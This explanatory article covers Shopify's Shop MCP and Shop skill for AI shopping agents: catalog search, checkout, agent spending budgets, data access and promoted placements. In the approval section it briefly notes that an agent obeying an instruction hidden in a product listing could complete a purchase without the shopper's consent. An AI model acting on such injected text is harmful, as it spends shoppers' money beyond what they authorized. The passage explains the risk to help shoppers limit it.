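# Buying through AI agents with Shopify's Shop MCP

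## What Shopify announced in October 2026

Shop MCP is a service from Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online stores for millions of businesses. It lets a shopper's own AI agent search for products, fill a cart and, with the shopper's authorization, buy. In August 2026 Shop MCP could only search. Shopify added purchases on 13 October 2026. It announced the launch in its changelog for outside developers as "Add shopping and Shop Pay checkout to any agent with Shop MCP" (Shopify, 2026).

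For example, a parent who has connected an assistant app to Shop, Shopify's account for shoppers, might ask it for a child's rain jacket under $80. The assistant searches more than a billion product listings and shows a handful, with prices and sellers. When the parent picks one, the assistant puts it in a cart, prepares a checkout with the store that sells it and shows the total. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that no order can go through until the shopper has approved both the amount and the payment method. Once the parent has done so, the assistant places the order and the store ships the jacket.

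### Shopify, its merchants and its shoppers

A merchant sells the jacket and receives the order, using Shopify's software to set up a store, take payment and track sales. Shopify does not own the jacket or run a marketplace like Amazon's. Drecksler (2026), in *Shopify opens Universal Commerce Protocol to all developers with full Catalog access*, recalled years of rumors that it would build one, with its app for shoppers as the likely starting point. Shopify instead made its merchants' products available to other companies' apps and assistants. An order that an agent places with a Shopify store therefore appears in the merchant's own admin dashboard, next to the orders that people placed themselves, as EconoTimes reported.

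Shoppers know Shopify mostly through the Shop app, where they search for products, follow deliveries and manage the agents they have connected. According to Shopify's help page for shoppers, *Using Shop with personal AI agents*, the app's order list includes orders from any store that emails receipts to the address on the Shop account, even if the store doesn't run on Shopify. Shop Pay, the account's wallet, stores the shopper's cards and addresses for checkout. A connected agent can read the default shipping address but not the card details.

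The search draws on Shopify Catalog, a collection of product listings from many merchants that Shopify made for software to read. Each listing describes one product and includes its title, price, images, options and seller. The price has its own field, with the currency beside it, whereas on a store's web page a program has to work out which number is the price and whether it still applies.

### How an agent reaches a store

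A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one shopper and can call outside software. It may be an assistant app or an agent that the shopper runs, such as OpenClaw or Hermes (Shopify's examples). The agent's language model can discuss rain jackets by itself, but it needs tools to get current prices or order anything. A tool is a named action, such as searching or reading a checkout, that the agent can call to get a structured reply.

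The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a service to offer tools to AI systems built by others. The agent connects to the service's server and receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. When the shopper's request fits one of the tools, the agent sends the server that tool's name and the inputs. The server does the work and returns data, which the agent uses to answer the shopper or make its next call. In the example, the jacket search is one call and adding the chosen jacket to the cart is another. Because the format is shared, Shopify can publish one server for agent makers to connect to, rather than negotiate and build a separate link to each assistant.

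MCP uses the same format for calendars and databases as for shops. For shopping specifically, Shopify and Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for how agents search, fill carts, check out and follow orders. Under UCP, the agent and the merchant each publish a profile, a short machine-readable statement of what they support. The two profiles together determine what a given sale can use, and the companies do not have to meet first. In the worked example in Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol*, the agent's profile covers checkout, fulfillment (delivering the order) and two ways to pay, Google Pay and Shop Pay.

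The two standards work together because software can exchange UCP messages over MCP. It can also exchange the same messages over several other formats. Shopify's *Agentic commerce for every developer* (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Stripe and Target among UCP's supporters.

A developer who uses Shop MCP can skip much of this. According to Shopify's current guide, *Build shopping into your agent*, Shop MCP requires neither a custom UCP profile nor an API key, the code a service uses to recognize a particular developer's software.

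### From one tool to seventeen

In August 2026, the Shop MCP had one tool, "search". According to that month's documentation, Shopify's *Shop MCP*, the tool took one input, a request in ordinary language such as "Show me some candles", and returned at most 30 products. An agent could not ask for the next 30. For each product, the reply gave a title, a price, images, the shop's name and a link, plus the price before any discount and the average review rating where those existed. It had no fields for sizes, stock or shipping cost. The parent in the example would have received a list of jackets, followed a link to a store's page to find out whether the right size was left, and done the rest by hand.

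The October version has 17 tools, according to Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* (2026). Shopify describes the service by stage of the purchase, so October can be compared with August.

| Stage | August 2026 | Since 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding products | One search, up to 30 results | Search and product details; after sign-in, the shopper's saved preferences help with the choice |
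| Cart | None | The agent adds and changes items |
| Checkout | None; a link to the merchant's product page | The agent creates one checkout for each merchant |
| Payment | The shopper pays without the agent | The shopper pays on the merchant's checkout page or, after sign-in, confirms and lets the agent complete the purchase |
| Past orders | None | After sign-in, the agent searches the orders that Shop tracks |

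Shopify also marked the August tool as read-only, so a bad result only wasted a shopper's click. Several of the October tools can make changes, including to the balance on a card, so the conditions on payment matter much more than anything in the earlier version.

According to Shopify's guide, where a shopper pays depends on whether they have signed in with Shop. A shopper who has not signed in can use the agent to search, fill a cart and open a checkout, but then reviews the order and pays on the merchant's checkout page. A shopper who has signed in confirms the total and selects a payment method, and the agent completes the checkout. This difference explains why early reports of the launch appear to disagree. EconoTimes wrote that checkout opens at the merchant's store, while Radar Digital wrote that the shopper can pay without leaving the assistant. The phrase "any agent" in Shopify's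 changelog is true of both cases, but only a signed-in shopper can buy in the way the headlines described.

Each checkout covers only one merchant, so if the parent also wants boots from a different store, the agent has to prepare two checkouts, each with its own total. The shopper is buying from two businesses, even though the conversation may feel like a visit to one large shop.

Agents can also buy from stores that do not run on Shopify, paying with a single-use card. Radar Digital noted that the launch version of Shop MCP does not send webhooks, which are automatic messages that notify another system of a change. An agent is therefore not notified when a shopper completes payment on a merchant's page. Its developer has to make it call the "get_checkout" tool at intervals until the reply shows a completed purchase.

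### How access widened

Before 13 October, some agents could already buy from Shopify's merchants, under conditions that Shop MCP later removed or loosened. Shopify opened up its product data first. In 2025 it gave "select apps and AI agents" access to Shopify Catalog, and other developers could sign up to be considered. In January 2026 it introduced UCP, at first for large partners such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, while everyone else had to join a waitlist. By 25 May, when Drecksler reported the change, Shopify had opened UCP and the Catalog to all developers. The company presented this on 17 June in a seasonal round of new features. From then on, developers needed an API key to search the Catalog, but no prior approval.

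In June, Shopify told developers that they could build everything from product search to checkout, but it restricted which agents could complete a purchase. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP*, documentation from the same month, has agents send the buyer to the merchant's storefront to pay, except for "trusted agents", which could complete a checkout directly. Shopify sorted agents into trust tiers, and only the higher tiers could finish a purchase. With most agents, then, the shopper still had to leave the conversation to pay. Shopify said shoppers often dropped out at that point, according to EconoTimes, which gave no figure.

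By June, people who ran their own agents could also install the Shop skill, a package that connects an agent such as OpenClaw to a Shop account. The agent could then search and prepare a checkout for the shopper to review and pay. With the shopper's permission, it could also place orders through Shop Pay, up to a spending limit. Agents could therefore already buy on a shopper's behalf before October, but Shopify restricted the skill to personal use. The terms prohibited building commercial products on the skill or collecting data from more than one Shop user, so a company that makes an assistant for thousands of customers could not use it.

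Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) describes how the company gave its storefronts WebMCP tools in August and then extended them to the checkout. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent working in the shopper's browser. Before 28 September, such an agent could search a store and fill a cart. News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) reports that from that date it could also change the delivery address or shipping option, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agreed. Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026) also describes the buyer's confirmation as the step before the order. A browser agent acts on the merchant's own page, in the same session as the shopper, while an agent that uses Shop MCP sends its calls to Shopify's server.

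Also in September, Shopify announced an arrangement with Meta for purchases through Meta's assistant Muse. This followed Shopify's older pattern of dealing with one large partner at a time, whereas Shop MCP is open to developers without such an agreement. Radar Digital reported that basic searches need no credentials and that only higher usage limits require an API key. Developers can also earn commission on sales. Shopify recommends Shop MCP as the starting point for most agents and apps, and its guide *Migrate from Storefront MCP* gives the same advice to makers of third-party assistants. The guide is for developers leaving Storefront MCP, an older service that worked with one store at a time. Shopify has removed that service's catalog and cart tools.

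The Catalog API is Shopify's direct connection for product search. In the October changelog, Shopify said that one form of access, the Global Catalog REST API, would stop serving traffic on 2 November, so developers who still depended on it had to move. Radar Digital wrote that developers who had already built on the Catalog API could carry on without mandatory changes, but this doesn't apply to those who used the REST API.

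A developer that builds directly on UCP and identifies buyers through its own accounts still needs Shopify's permission before its agent can complete a checkout. Without that permission, the buyer pays on the merchant's page, much as in June. Agents using Shop MCP don't need separate permission, because the buyer signs in with Shop and Shopify handles identity and consent. The October launch therefore opened payment to far more agents through Shopify's own account system.

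Shopify's wallet, Shop Pay, has changed again since the launch. *Shopify adds Visa, Mastercard, AmEx token technology for AI agents* (Hwang, 2026) relayed a 28 October report in The Information that Shopify had added the three card networks' agent payment technology to Shop Pay. An authorized agent can pay from the shopper's card using a token that substitutes for the card information, without seeing the actual details.

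## Connecting an agent and setting what it may spend

A shopper can connect an agent to Shop in two ways. An assistant app such as Claude connects to Shop MCP through a server address that the shopper enters once. An agent that the shopper runs, such as OpenClaw or Hermes, can install the Shop skill, a file of instructions for shopping through a Shop account. Both kinds of agent can search and prepare an order, but in Shopify's documentation, only the Shop skill has a setting that lets the agent pay without the shopper approving each purchase. The choice of connection therefore affects how much an agent could spend by mistake.

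### Adding Shop to an assistant

Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, uses the word "connector" for a link to an outside service. Shopify's August documentation gives these steps for Claude on the web:

1. Open the connectors page in the "Customize" area.
2. Select "Add custom connector".
3. Label it "Shop" and enter the server address, which is the secure (https) address at the domain shop.app with the path /mcp.
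4. Select "Add".

Shopify wrote these steps when Shop MCP could only search, and the procedure differs from one assistant to another.

After adding the connector, the parent looking for a rain jacket can reach a checkout without signing in. Signing in with Shop adds saved preferences and past orders. EconoTimes reported that it also adds saved addresses and Shop Pay. Shopify also lets the company behind an assistant link its user accounts to Shop accounts, so some shoppers will connect through the assistant's account settings.

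### Installing the Shop skill

A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a request calls for it. Shopify's *Shop CLI Skill* gives the agent rules for shopping, from how to lay out a product in a chat message to what it must check with the shopper before paying. The agent shops using a small program called "shop", which it installs on the computer where it runs. If it can't install the program, it can send the same requests to Shopify directly.

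The shopper gives the agent the link to the skill and asks the agent to install it. Hermes also has a command for this, which Johnson's *Shop* lists as `hermes skills install official/productivity/shop`.

Under the skill's rules, a signed-out agent must offer sign-in before it shows any products, and then wait for an answer. If the shopper declines, the agent searches anyway. If the shopper accepts, sign-in takes place in a browser:

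1. The agent requests a code from Shop, giving a name for itself and its device, such as "Max - Mac Mini".
2. It sends the shopper a link that contains the code.
3. The shopper opens the link, signs in on Shop's own page and tells the agent when this is done.
4. The agent collects its access tokens, which are codes that it will send with later requests to show that the shopper has let it in.

The shopper logs in directly with Shop, and the agent holds only the tokens. The skill requires sign-in earlier in a purchase than Shop MCP does. An agent using the skill can search while signed out, but the shopper must sign in before it can build a checkout and see the shipping cost.

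In the current version of the skill, the agent keeps its tokens in secure storage and, according to Shopify's help page, stays signed in until its access expires. Closing the chat no longer disconnects the agent, so a shopper who has finished with it has to disconnect it themselves. In an earlier version, which Nous Research's *Shop App* reproduces for Hermes users, the agent had to discard its tokens at the end of each conversation and could not pay for anything.

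### What a signed-in agent can see

A shopper who connects an agent through the Shop skill shares the name, email address and phone number on their Shop profile. The agent can also read the default shipping address and phone number in their Shop Pay wallet, and their spending limit if they have set one. Shop uses the shopper's profile to personalize the order of the agent's search results.

Order history probably reveals the most, because it draws on emailed receipts from other stores, including Amazon in Shopify's example. The agent gets a list of orders that Shop has already compiled from the receipts, so it does not open the mailbox. Even so, a parent who connects an agent to buy one jacket may also be giving it a record of gifts, medical supplies and books bought from stores that have nothing to do with Shopify.

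The agent is likely to use that record. Shopify's instructions allow it to run up to ten order searches after sign-in to learn which brands and products the shopper prefers, and to apply what it learns to its own searches. They forbid it to ask about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, but past purchases can suggest all of these. Shopify also disclaims responsibility for how an agent uses the information. What happens to the information next depends on the agent's maker and where the agent runs.

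The agent never receives the card details, so it cannot leak them, but it may still be able to spend. When the shopper turns on payment without approval, Shop issues a payment token, a code that lets the agent charge the wallet up to the limit. *Shop CLI Skill* tells the agent to keep payment tokens only in memory and never save them.

Shopify lists each item an assistant can see through the skill, but its guide to Shop MCP has no such list. A shopper should therefore expect a signed-in assistant to see roughly the same things through Shop MCP, apart from the spending limit.

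### Paying for a prepared checkout or setting a budget

An agent with the Shop skill starts out unable to pay. It fills in a checkout with the shopper's name, contact details, address and chosen items, then sends a link. The shopper opens the link, reads the order and pays. The parent buying the rain jacket therefore sees the store, the size and the total on a checkout page before paying.

The alternative is an agent budget. The shopper sets it in the Shop app, since the agent can suggest a budget but cannot create one. Shopify's help page gives the route:

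1. On the home tab, tap the account icon, then the settings icon.
2. Tap "Connections" and choose the agent.
3. Turn on the payment setting, which the help page calls "Allow agent to pay for me" in one place and "Pay without approval" in another.
4. Choose a weekly, monthly or total budget.
5. Pick one of the preset amounts or enter a custom one.

The same screen later shows how much of the budget remains. The agent can also check whether enough is left for an order before preparing it.

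A shopper who sets a budget can't choose which card the agent charges. The agent first tries the card that the shopper used last, and if that fails, it tries the other valid cards in the wallet. The checkout fails only if every card fails. If the parent paid for a work trip yesterday with a company card saved in Shop Pay, the agent will charge today's jacket to the company card. A shopper also can't rely on a nearly empty card to stop an agent from overspending, because the agent will charge the next card in the wallet. Removing cards from the wallet would avoid both problems but would be less convenient. With Shop MCP, the shopper selects the payment method for each purchase.

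A budget works only at stores that accept agent payments through Shop, which can affect what the agent recommends. Suppose the parent has set a budget and likes a jacket from a store that doesn't accept these payments. Shopify instructs the agent to look for similar products elsewhere and message the shopper about them. A parent who wants that particular jacket may have to insist on it and ask for a link to pay for it the usual way.

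Shopify also has the agent promote the budget. After sending the first payment link in a conversation, the agent must send a separate message offering to "complete checkouts without asking each time". The shopper gets this offer just when they have a form to deal with, which is when it will seem most attractive. The agent may make the offer only once per session unless the shopper raises it again, and it must not press the point. But the skill contains no matching reminder to review, lower or turn off a budget.

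### How much a budget puts at risk

The amount on the settings screen is the most an agent can spend in one period. How much it can spend over a year depends on whether the budget renews.

The skill's reference file *Direct Auth, Checkout, And Orders API*, which survives in a copy on an unofficial site, shows how Shop reports a budget to an agent. The example budget has a $100 limit with $57.50 remaining. Its renewal type is "monthly" and its renewal date is 1 May 2026, so monthly budgets refill automatically. The file has no weekly example, but weekly budgets presumably refill too, since otherwise they would hardly differ from total ones.

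| Budget | Most the agent can spend in a year |
|---|---|
| $100 total | $100 |
| $100 monthly | $1,200 |
| $100 weekly | $5,200, if the budget renews each week |

A shopper who picks $100 in each case could easily think the three are similar. The yearly figures apply only if nobody notices for a whole year, which is unlikely if the agent is buying things the shopper never wanted. A better estimate of the likely loss is the limit multiplied by the number of periods that pass before the shopper checks. If an agent starts buying the wrong things on the day a weekly $100 budget renews, and the shopper checks the card statement four weeks later, the agent could have spent $400. With a total budget of $100, it could have spent no more than $100, however long the shopper took to check.

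Renewal also lets an agent spend more than the limit in a short time. In the reference file's example, the agent could spend the remaining $57.50 on 30 April and another $100 on 1 May, for a total of $157.50 in two days.

The budget caps total purchases, and the steps in the help page include no separate cap per order or store, so one wrong order can use up the whole amount. Each agent also has its own budget, so a shopper who gives two agents $100 a month each has probably authorized $200 a month.

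For a first trial, a small total budget is safest because once it runs out, the agent can't spend more until the shopper decides to allow it. A weekly or monthly budget suits recurring purchases, such as coffee or pet food, and the shopper can set it close to what those purchases cost.

### Which connection requires approval

Sources appear to conflict on whether the shopper must approve each purchase. The June 2026 version of Shopify's help page describes a setting that lets shoppers have an agent place orders "without manually approving each purchase". EconoTimes and Radar Digital, reporting on the October launch, say the shopper approves every order.

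The help page and the October reports are both accurate, because the help page covers the Shop skill and the reports cover Shop MCP, a different connection. The November version of Shopify's guide to Shop MCP has the same rule as the reports and does not mention budgets. The table also includes the WebMCP rule that Southern reported.

| Connection | What the shopper does before an order goes through | Budget available? |
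|---|---|---|
| Shop MCP, signed out | Reviews the order and pays on the merchant's checkout page | No |
| Shop MCP, signed in, Shopify store | Confirms the total and selects a payment method | None documented |
| Shop MCP, store outside Shopify | Authorizes the purchase in the Shop app, which gives the agent a single-use card | None documented |
| WebMCP, in the shopper's browser | Confirms the order | None documented |
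| Shop skill, payment setting off | Opens the prepared checkout and pays | Yes, if the shopper turns it on |
| Shop skill, payment setting on | Need not approve each purchase, though the agent should still ask | Yes |

Shopify's instructions for the skill seem inconsistent on the last row. Shopify tells the agent to offer a budget so that it can complete checkouts "without asking each time", but allows it to complete a budget purchase only with the shopper's explicit permission, after it has confirmed the product option, quantity, price, address, shipping method and total. Elsewhere, Shopify tells the agent not to ask the shopper to authorize the payment again, since the shopper did so when setting the budget.

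Taken together, the instructions suggest that a budget lets the shopper skip the payment page, but the agent still asks for approval in the chat before ordering. An agent that follows them would ask the parent something like "Shall I order the blue jacket in size 6, $64 with standard shipping to your home?" and place the order when the parent agrees.

The question in the chat is a weaker safeguard than the payment page, though. With the setting off, Shop gives the agent nothing to pay with, so the agent could not complete the purchase even if it ignored its instructions. Turning the setting on gives the agent a way to pay, and only its instructions require it to ask first. The "shop" program completes a checkout only if the command includes "--confirm", but the agent types that itself. An agent that misread the conversation, or followed an instruction hidden in a product listing, could add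 it without the shopper's agreement.

A shopper deciding whether to turn on the setting should therefore rely on the budget limit, which Shop tracks, rather than on the agent's question, because the agent will usually but not always ask. According to Shopify's help page, the shopper is responsible for orders placed this way.

### Approving each order or delegating some

Shoppers who approve each order can catch mistakes that a spending limit would miss. An agent may pick size 6 for a child who wears size 8, or send a gift to the parent's own address, and still stay well within a $100 limit. A shopper who reads the order before agreeing to it can correct these mistakes without having to return anything.

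Approval protects shoppers only if they read the order before approving it. People who must approve the same kind of request many times tend to stop looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Shopping agents seem likely to cause it, because most of their orders will be right. After twenty correct orders, the parent may check only the total on the twenty-first. Shopify's help page and the skill's instructions give no figures on how often shoppers change or refuse an order that an agent has prepared, so it is hard to tell how much protection approval provides in practice.

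The form of the approval probably matters too. A prepared checkout takes the shopper to a different page, laid out like any other online order, where paying is a deliberate act. In a chat, the shopper can approve the order with one word, perhaps between other messages. The skill's rules partly make up for this. The agent must state the details of the order and show any warning attached to the checkout, such as a final sale or an age restriction. If the merchant's notice is a formal disclosure, the agent must repeat it word for word. These additions make the message longer, however, and a tired shopper may skip more of it.

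Unlike approval, a budget limits the loss even when the shopper isn't paying attention, but it doesn't help make an individual order correct. It suits a repeat order of the same coffee from the same store, because the agent can get little wrong and weekly approvals mostly train the shopper to approve without reading. The rain jacket is worth reviewing every time because it involves a size, a color, a seller and a judgment about quality. Letting the agent buy the coffee without approval might even lead the shopper to review the jacket more carefully, because they would see fewer requests and each would be more likely to need thought.

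The Shop app has no setting for this division, since the budget applies to whatever the agent buys. A shopper can come close to it by setting the limit just above the cost of the routine order. A $20 weekly budget would pay for the coffee but not a $64 jacket, which the parent would have to approve and pay for separately. Telling the agent which products it may buy by itself would also help, but this again depends on the agent following the instruction, since Shop does not enforce it.

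The decision is simpler for someone who uses an assistant through Shop MCP, because approval is the only documented option. The remaining risk is approving an order without reading it carefully. Checking the size, address and total on each order takes a few seconds and catches the most common mistakes in online orders.

### Ending an agent's access

A shopper can withdraw permission to pay at any time on the "Connections" screen, where they set the budget. With the payment setting off, the agent can prepare checkouts but cannot pay for them. It stays signed in and can still read the shopper's address and order history, because that access comes with the connection rather than the budget.

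To cut off that access as well, the shopper has to disconnect the agent, which Shopify says they can do in the Shop app. An agent with the skill can also sign out with the command "shop auth logout", but a shopper who no longer trusts an agent should use the app rather than rely on the agent to do it.

Revoking access stops the agent from reading anything new or placing further orders. It doesn't erase what the agent has already read, such as an address or a list of purchases saved in its notes or chat history. The shopper has to delete those wherever the agent keeps them. Orders already placed also stand, and a shopper who doesn't want them has to cancel or return them through the store.

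## Searching a catalog of more than a billion listings

Once a shopper connects an agent, the agent can search Shopify Catalog. When Shopify launched Shop MCP in October 2026, it said the Catalog contained more than 1 billion products. That number is hard to interpret because Shopify has published several other figures for the same collection.

### What the number counts

In January 2026 Shopify described the Catalog as a collection of "billions of products", according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify opens its Catalog service to all merchants via a new Agentic plan* (2026). In June, chief executive Tobi Lütke also spoke of billions. Yet Shopify's developer documentation, still online in November, says agents search "hundreds of millions of Shopify listings".

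Growth can't explain the gap, since the January figure is larger than the one still online in November. Shopify may be counting different things. The Catalog has separate records for each product, each merchant's listing of it and each variant (one combination of options such as size and color). If three stores sell the same boot in ten sizes and two colors, Shopify could count that as one product, three listings or 60 variants. Hundreds of millions of listings could contain billions of variants. "Shopify listings" might also exclude products from stores that run on other software. Shopify doesn't say which unit it uses, so both explanations are guesses.

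The number of listings matters less to a shopper than whether the Catalog includes the stores they would want to buy from. An agent that searches the Catalog directly can page through at most 1,000 results, however many products match, and will usually show the shopper only a few.

### How listings get in

Shopify automatically adds a Shopify store's products to the Catalog if the store and the products meet its requirements. A merchant can keep products out of particular AI channels but can't leave the Catalog.

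Businesses whose stores run on other software can add their products to the Catalog through Shopify's Agentic plan. The Keyword reported that the plan is for brands that use Magento, Salesforce Commerce Cloud or a system of their own. They keep their existing store, and Shopify distributes the products they upload across its AI shopping network. Shopify opened a waitlist for the plan in January and later made it available worldwide.

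Shopify is also testing a way to add products to the catalog without requiring merchants to publish anything through Shopify. According to Shopify's *Global Catalog extension*, these "external offers" are products indexed from merchants' own websites. They cover only merchants that sell to the United States, and an agent sees them only if Shopify has enabled access for the agent's developer and the agent requests them in its search. Shopify does not verify the data. Merchants can ask for their offers to be removed.

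| | Listing published through Shopify | External offer (beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The price the buyer pays for the item | The price on the merchant's page at the last refresh, if there is one |
| Stock | Shows whether the item is available, and sometimes that it is running low | No stock tracking |
| Store policies | Links, when available | Links may be missing |
| Buying | Checkout link | Link to the merchant's own product page |
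| Promoted placement | Possible | Never |

The stock field marks every external offer as available for as long as the offer is listed, so an agent that relies on it could tell a shopper that sold-out boots are in stock. Shopify tells developers to confirm availability on the merchant's page first, and forbids them to build a cart or checkout for an external offer. It isn't clear how that rule fits with Shop MCP's single-use cards, which let an agent buy from stores outside Shopify.

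There seems to be no public list of which large retailers are in the Catalog and which are missing. Loupia (2026), in *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur*, reported in September that Amazon bars unauthorized agents from buying on its site. That ban covers only purchases, so it doesn't show whether the Catalog includes Amazon's listings. Amazon and Target both support UCP, but a company can support a shared standard without supplying its products to Shopify.

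An agent can check whether the catalog includes a particular store by limiting a search to that store's web address. If the search returns nothing, the agent should read the messages that accompany the reply, because Shopify may not have recognized the address. If it did, an empty result shows only that no products from that store matched the search. The check may also miss a store that appears only through external offers.

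### Turning a request into a search

Shopify gives "waterproof hiking boots under $150" as one example of what a shopper might ask. Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP* explains how such a search works for developers who connect to the Catalog directly. Shop MCP uses the same Catalog but may not offer an agent every filter or field.

The agent's language model first splits the request into search text and filters. It can add details that it already has, such as the shopper's size, or ask for them. For a shopper in Denver who wears a size 10, the search might look like this:

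| What the shopper wants | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Waterproof hiking boots | Search text: "waterproof hiking boots" |
| Under $150 | Maximum price: 15000, in cents |
| Size 10 | Size filter: "10" |
| New boots | Condition filter: "new" |
| Delivery to Denver | Country, region and postal code |
| Good reviews | Minimum rating and minimum number of ratings |

An agent can also send a sentence about the shopper's purpose. Shopify's example is "Customer runs marathons and needs road shoes". For the boots, the sentence might mention a week of wet trails in October.

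An agent can filter by price but not by "waterproof", because the only product attributes it can filter by are color, size and target gender. If the agent tries to add a waterproof filter, the search ignores it and returns a message about it. The agent has to include "waterproof" in the search text instead, so boots that are only water-resistant could appear in the results.

Unless the agent changes the settings, the search leaves out items that are not ready for sale but includes secondhand goods. A shopper who asks for "boots" and expects new ones depends on the agent to filter out used pairs.

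The price filter uses cents, so an agent that enters 150 is searching for boots under $1.50. The filter applies only to the item's price, so shipping or tax can take the order over the limit. With a $150 limit, for example, $145 boots with $12 shipping would pass the filter but cost $157.

### What comes back

The reply contains ten products by default, but the agent can ask for up to 50 at a time. It also includes an estimate of the total number of matches. Shopify's documentation has a made-up search for "trail running shoes" with the same $150 limit. The reply gives an estimate of 142 matches and shows one shoe at $59.99, with a rating of 4.5 from 120 ratings.

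For each product, the agent can receive:

- the title, a description and images, and sometimes video or a 3D model
- the price and currency, and a higher "list price" if the merchant shares one
- the sizes, colors and other options
- the average rating and the number of ratings
- the condition and whether the item is available
- the seller's name and web address, with links to policies such as refunds
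- links to the product page and to checkout.

The documented reply contains much more than the August version of Shop MCP returned, but it still has no field for shipping cost, tax or the text of reviews. An agent can report that 120 people gave the boots an average of 4.5, but to learn that many of them found the toe too narrow, it would have to read the product page or look for reviews elsewhere.

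The agent also gets no price history, so it can't tell from the reply whether anyone ever paid a product's list price, which is a comparison figure the merchant supplies. An agent could present the running shoe in Shopify's example as half price because its list price is $119.99, even if the shoe never sold for that much.

Shopify's AI writes or adds to some of the other fields, including the description, technical specifications, top features and "unique selling points". It also infers the condition label, so a filter for new boots depends partly on that inference. Shopify warns developers that these fields vary in accuracy and shouldn't be treated as the merchant's own words. If a listing includes "waterproof" in its features, the merchant may have written that or Shopify's AI may have inferred it. It's safer for a shopper who needs waterproof boots to have the agent check the merchant's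 page before buying.

### Opening one product

When the shopper likes a pair, the agent calls the "get_product" tool for the full record. If the agent specifies a color or size, the reply shows which of the remaining options exist and which are available. In Shopify's example, the black shoe comes in size 11, but that size is out of stock.

An agent can list option names in order of importance, and if the exact combination isn't available, the tool drops the last one first. The sample request in Shopify's *About Catalogs* lists color before size. That might be fine for a phone case with two size names, but an agent shopping for boots should put size first, because copying the sample could return the right color in a size the shopper can't wear.

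Product warnings, such as "Contains natural rubber latex", also appear only at this stage, not in search results. An agent that recommends boots straight from the search could miss a warning that matters to someone with a latex allergy. Merchants may not supply a warning, so a product without one isn't necessarily safe.

### Checking the price and stock again

Prices and stock can change while a shopper is deciding. Shopify lets developers keep a copy of a price or stock status for at most ten minutes, compared with 24 hours for titles and descriptions. If the shopper returns to the conversation an hour later, the agent has to fetch the price again.

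An agent can refresh a whole shortlist without a new search. The "lookup_catalog" tool takes up to 50 product identifiers or Shopify product links in one call and returns their current records. The agent can also use it to check a link that a friend has sent to the shopper.

The ten-minute rule limits the age of the agent's copy, but it doesn't guarantee that a merchant's price change reaches the Catalog within ten minutes. So the shopper should treat the total at checkout as the price, especially during a sale.

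### Searching with a photo

A shopper who sees boots they like on someone else can send the agent a photo, and the search returns products that look similar. If the shopper adds text, the search uses the text for what they want and the photo for style, shape or pattern.

Adding text to a photo search helps with hiking boots, because a photo can show a high ankle and a heavy sole but not a waterproof lining or the price. The agent can also search for products similar to one it has already found, which helps when the first pair is right except for the price.

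### Several sellers, one product

Many stores may sell the same boot. Shopify groups their offers under one Universal Product ID, so the boot appears as a single result with several sellers. Without grouping, all ten results on a page could be the same popular boot.

Grouping makes it easier to compare sellers, but the agent has to keep track of which details belong to the group and which belong to each merchant. The group has an overall rating, while each merchant's offer may have its own. Shopify tells developers not to substitute one for the other. Refund policies and product warnings also belong to each merchant's listing, so an agent that quotes the lowest price from one store and the return policy from another is describing an offer that doesn't exist.

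Shopify uses AI models to categorize and standardize listings, and merchants can influence how it groups their variants. Shopify doesn't say how often the grouping is wrong. Mistakes seem most likely between nearly identical products, such as last year's boot and this year's, or a leather version and a synthetic one. If one seller's price is far below the others in the group, the agent should compare the model number and photos before treating the listing as a bargain.

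### Who decides the order of the results

Shopify ranks the results, and then the assistant or agent decides what the shopper sees. It might show three of the ten pairs, reorder them or recommend only one. Shopify tells merchants that each AI channel controls the final ranking and wording. Two assistants can therefore give different answers to the same request, even when both search the same Catalog.

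Shopify also adjusts its ranking to a signed-in shopper's personalization settings. A developer who uses the Catalog directly can request this by sending a code linked to the shopper's Shop account. Shopify doesn't document how much weight these settings have relative to price, rating or how closely a listing matches the wording of the request.

Personalization probably helps with clothes, where taste matters. It may be less useful to someone who wants the cheapest boots that meet a specification, since a history of expensive purchases could push cheaper pairs down the list. A shopper who suspects this can repeat the search while signed out and compare the results. The price filter works whether or not the shopper is signed in.

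### Promoted placements

Shopify can also include paid results in the ranking. In June, it described these promoted placements as a future source of income for developers. According to Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements*, the program was in developer preview in November 2026, with a waitlist and access mostly by invitation.

A developer in the program turns on commission for a saved set of search preferences. Searches that use those preferences can return promoted products among the ordinary ones. If the shopper clicks a promoted result and buys within seven days, Shopify pays the developer 0.3% of the value of eligible items. Merchants can add to the commission through Shop Campaigns, Shopify's advertising program, for products sold in the United States.

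On a $140 pair of boots, the 0.3% base commission is 42 cents. At 1.5%, the combined rate in Shopify's example, it would be $2.10, or five times as much. The developer gets the higher amount only if the shopper completes the purchase in the Shop app or on shop.com. If the agent places the order through Shopify's cart and checkout tools for developers, the developer gets the base commission.

These sums are small for one order, but they could influence the design of an assistant with millions of users. External offers pay no commission, so a developer in the program has a financial reason to favor products from Shopify's merchants even when a store elsewhere has a better pair.

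Shoppers depend on the developer to tell them that a placement is paid. Shopify marks each promoted product in the data it sends to the agent. It tells developers to label these products, to inform users that the developer may earn a commission, and not to hide the notice in a footer. It doesn't prescribe the wording or add a label that shoppers are certain to see.

A label could easily disappear in a conversation, because an agent may condense ten results into two sentences or read them aloud. The label also appears only in search replies. If the agent later opens the same boots with "get_product" to compare them with another pair, the new record doesn't show that the placement was paid, and the agent has to remember it from the search. A shopper can ask whether the assistant earns money from any of its suggestions, though the answer's reliability depends on the developer's instructions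 to the agent.

### The claim that Catalog searches sell twice as well

In June, Shopify told developers that AI searches using the Catalog "convert at 2x the rate" of searches using scraped data, meaning they lead to a purchase twice as often as searches using information that software has copied from web pages. Shopify made the same claim to merchants and explained that clean, structured data is easier for agents to read and present accurately.

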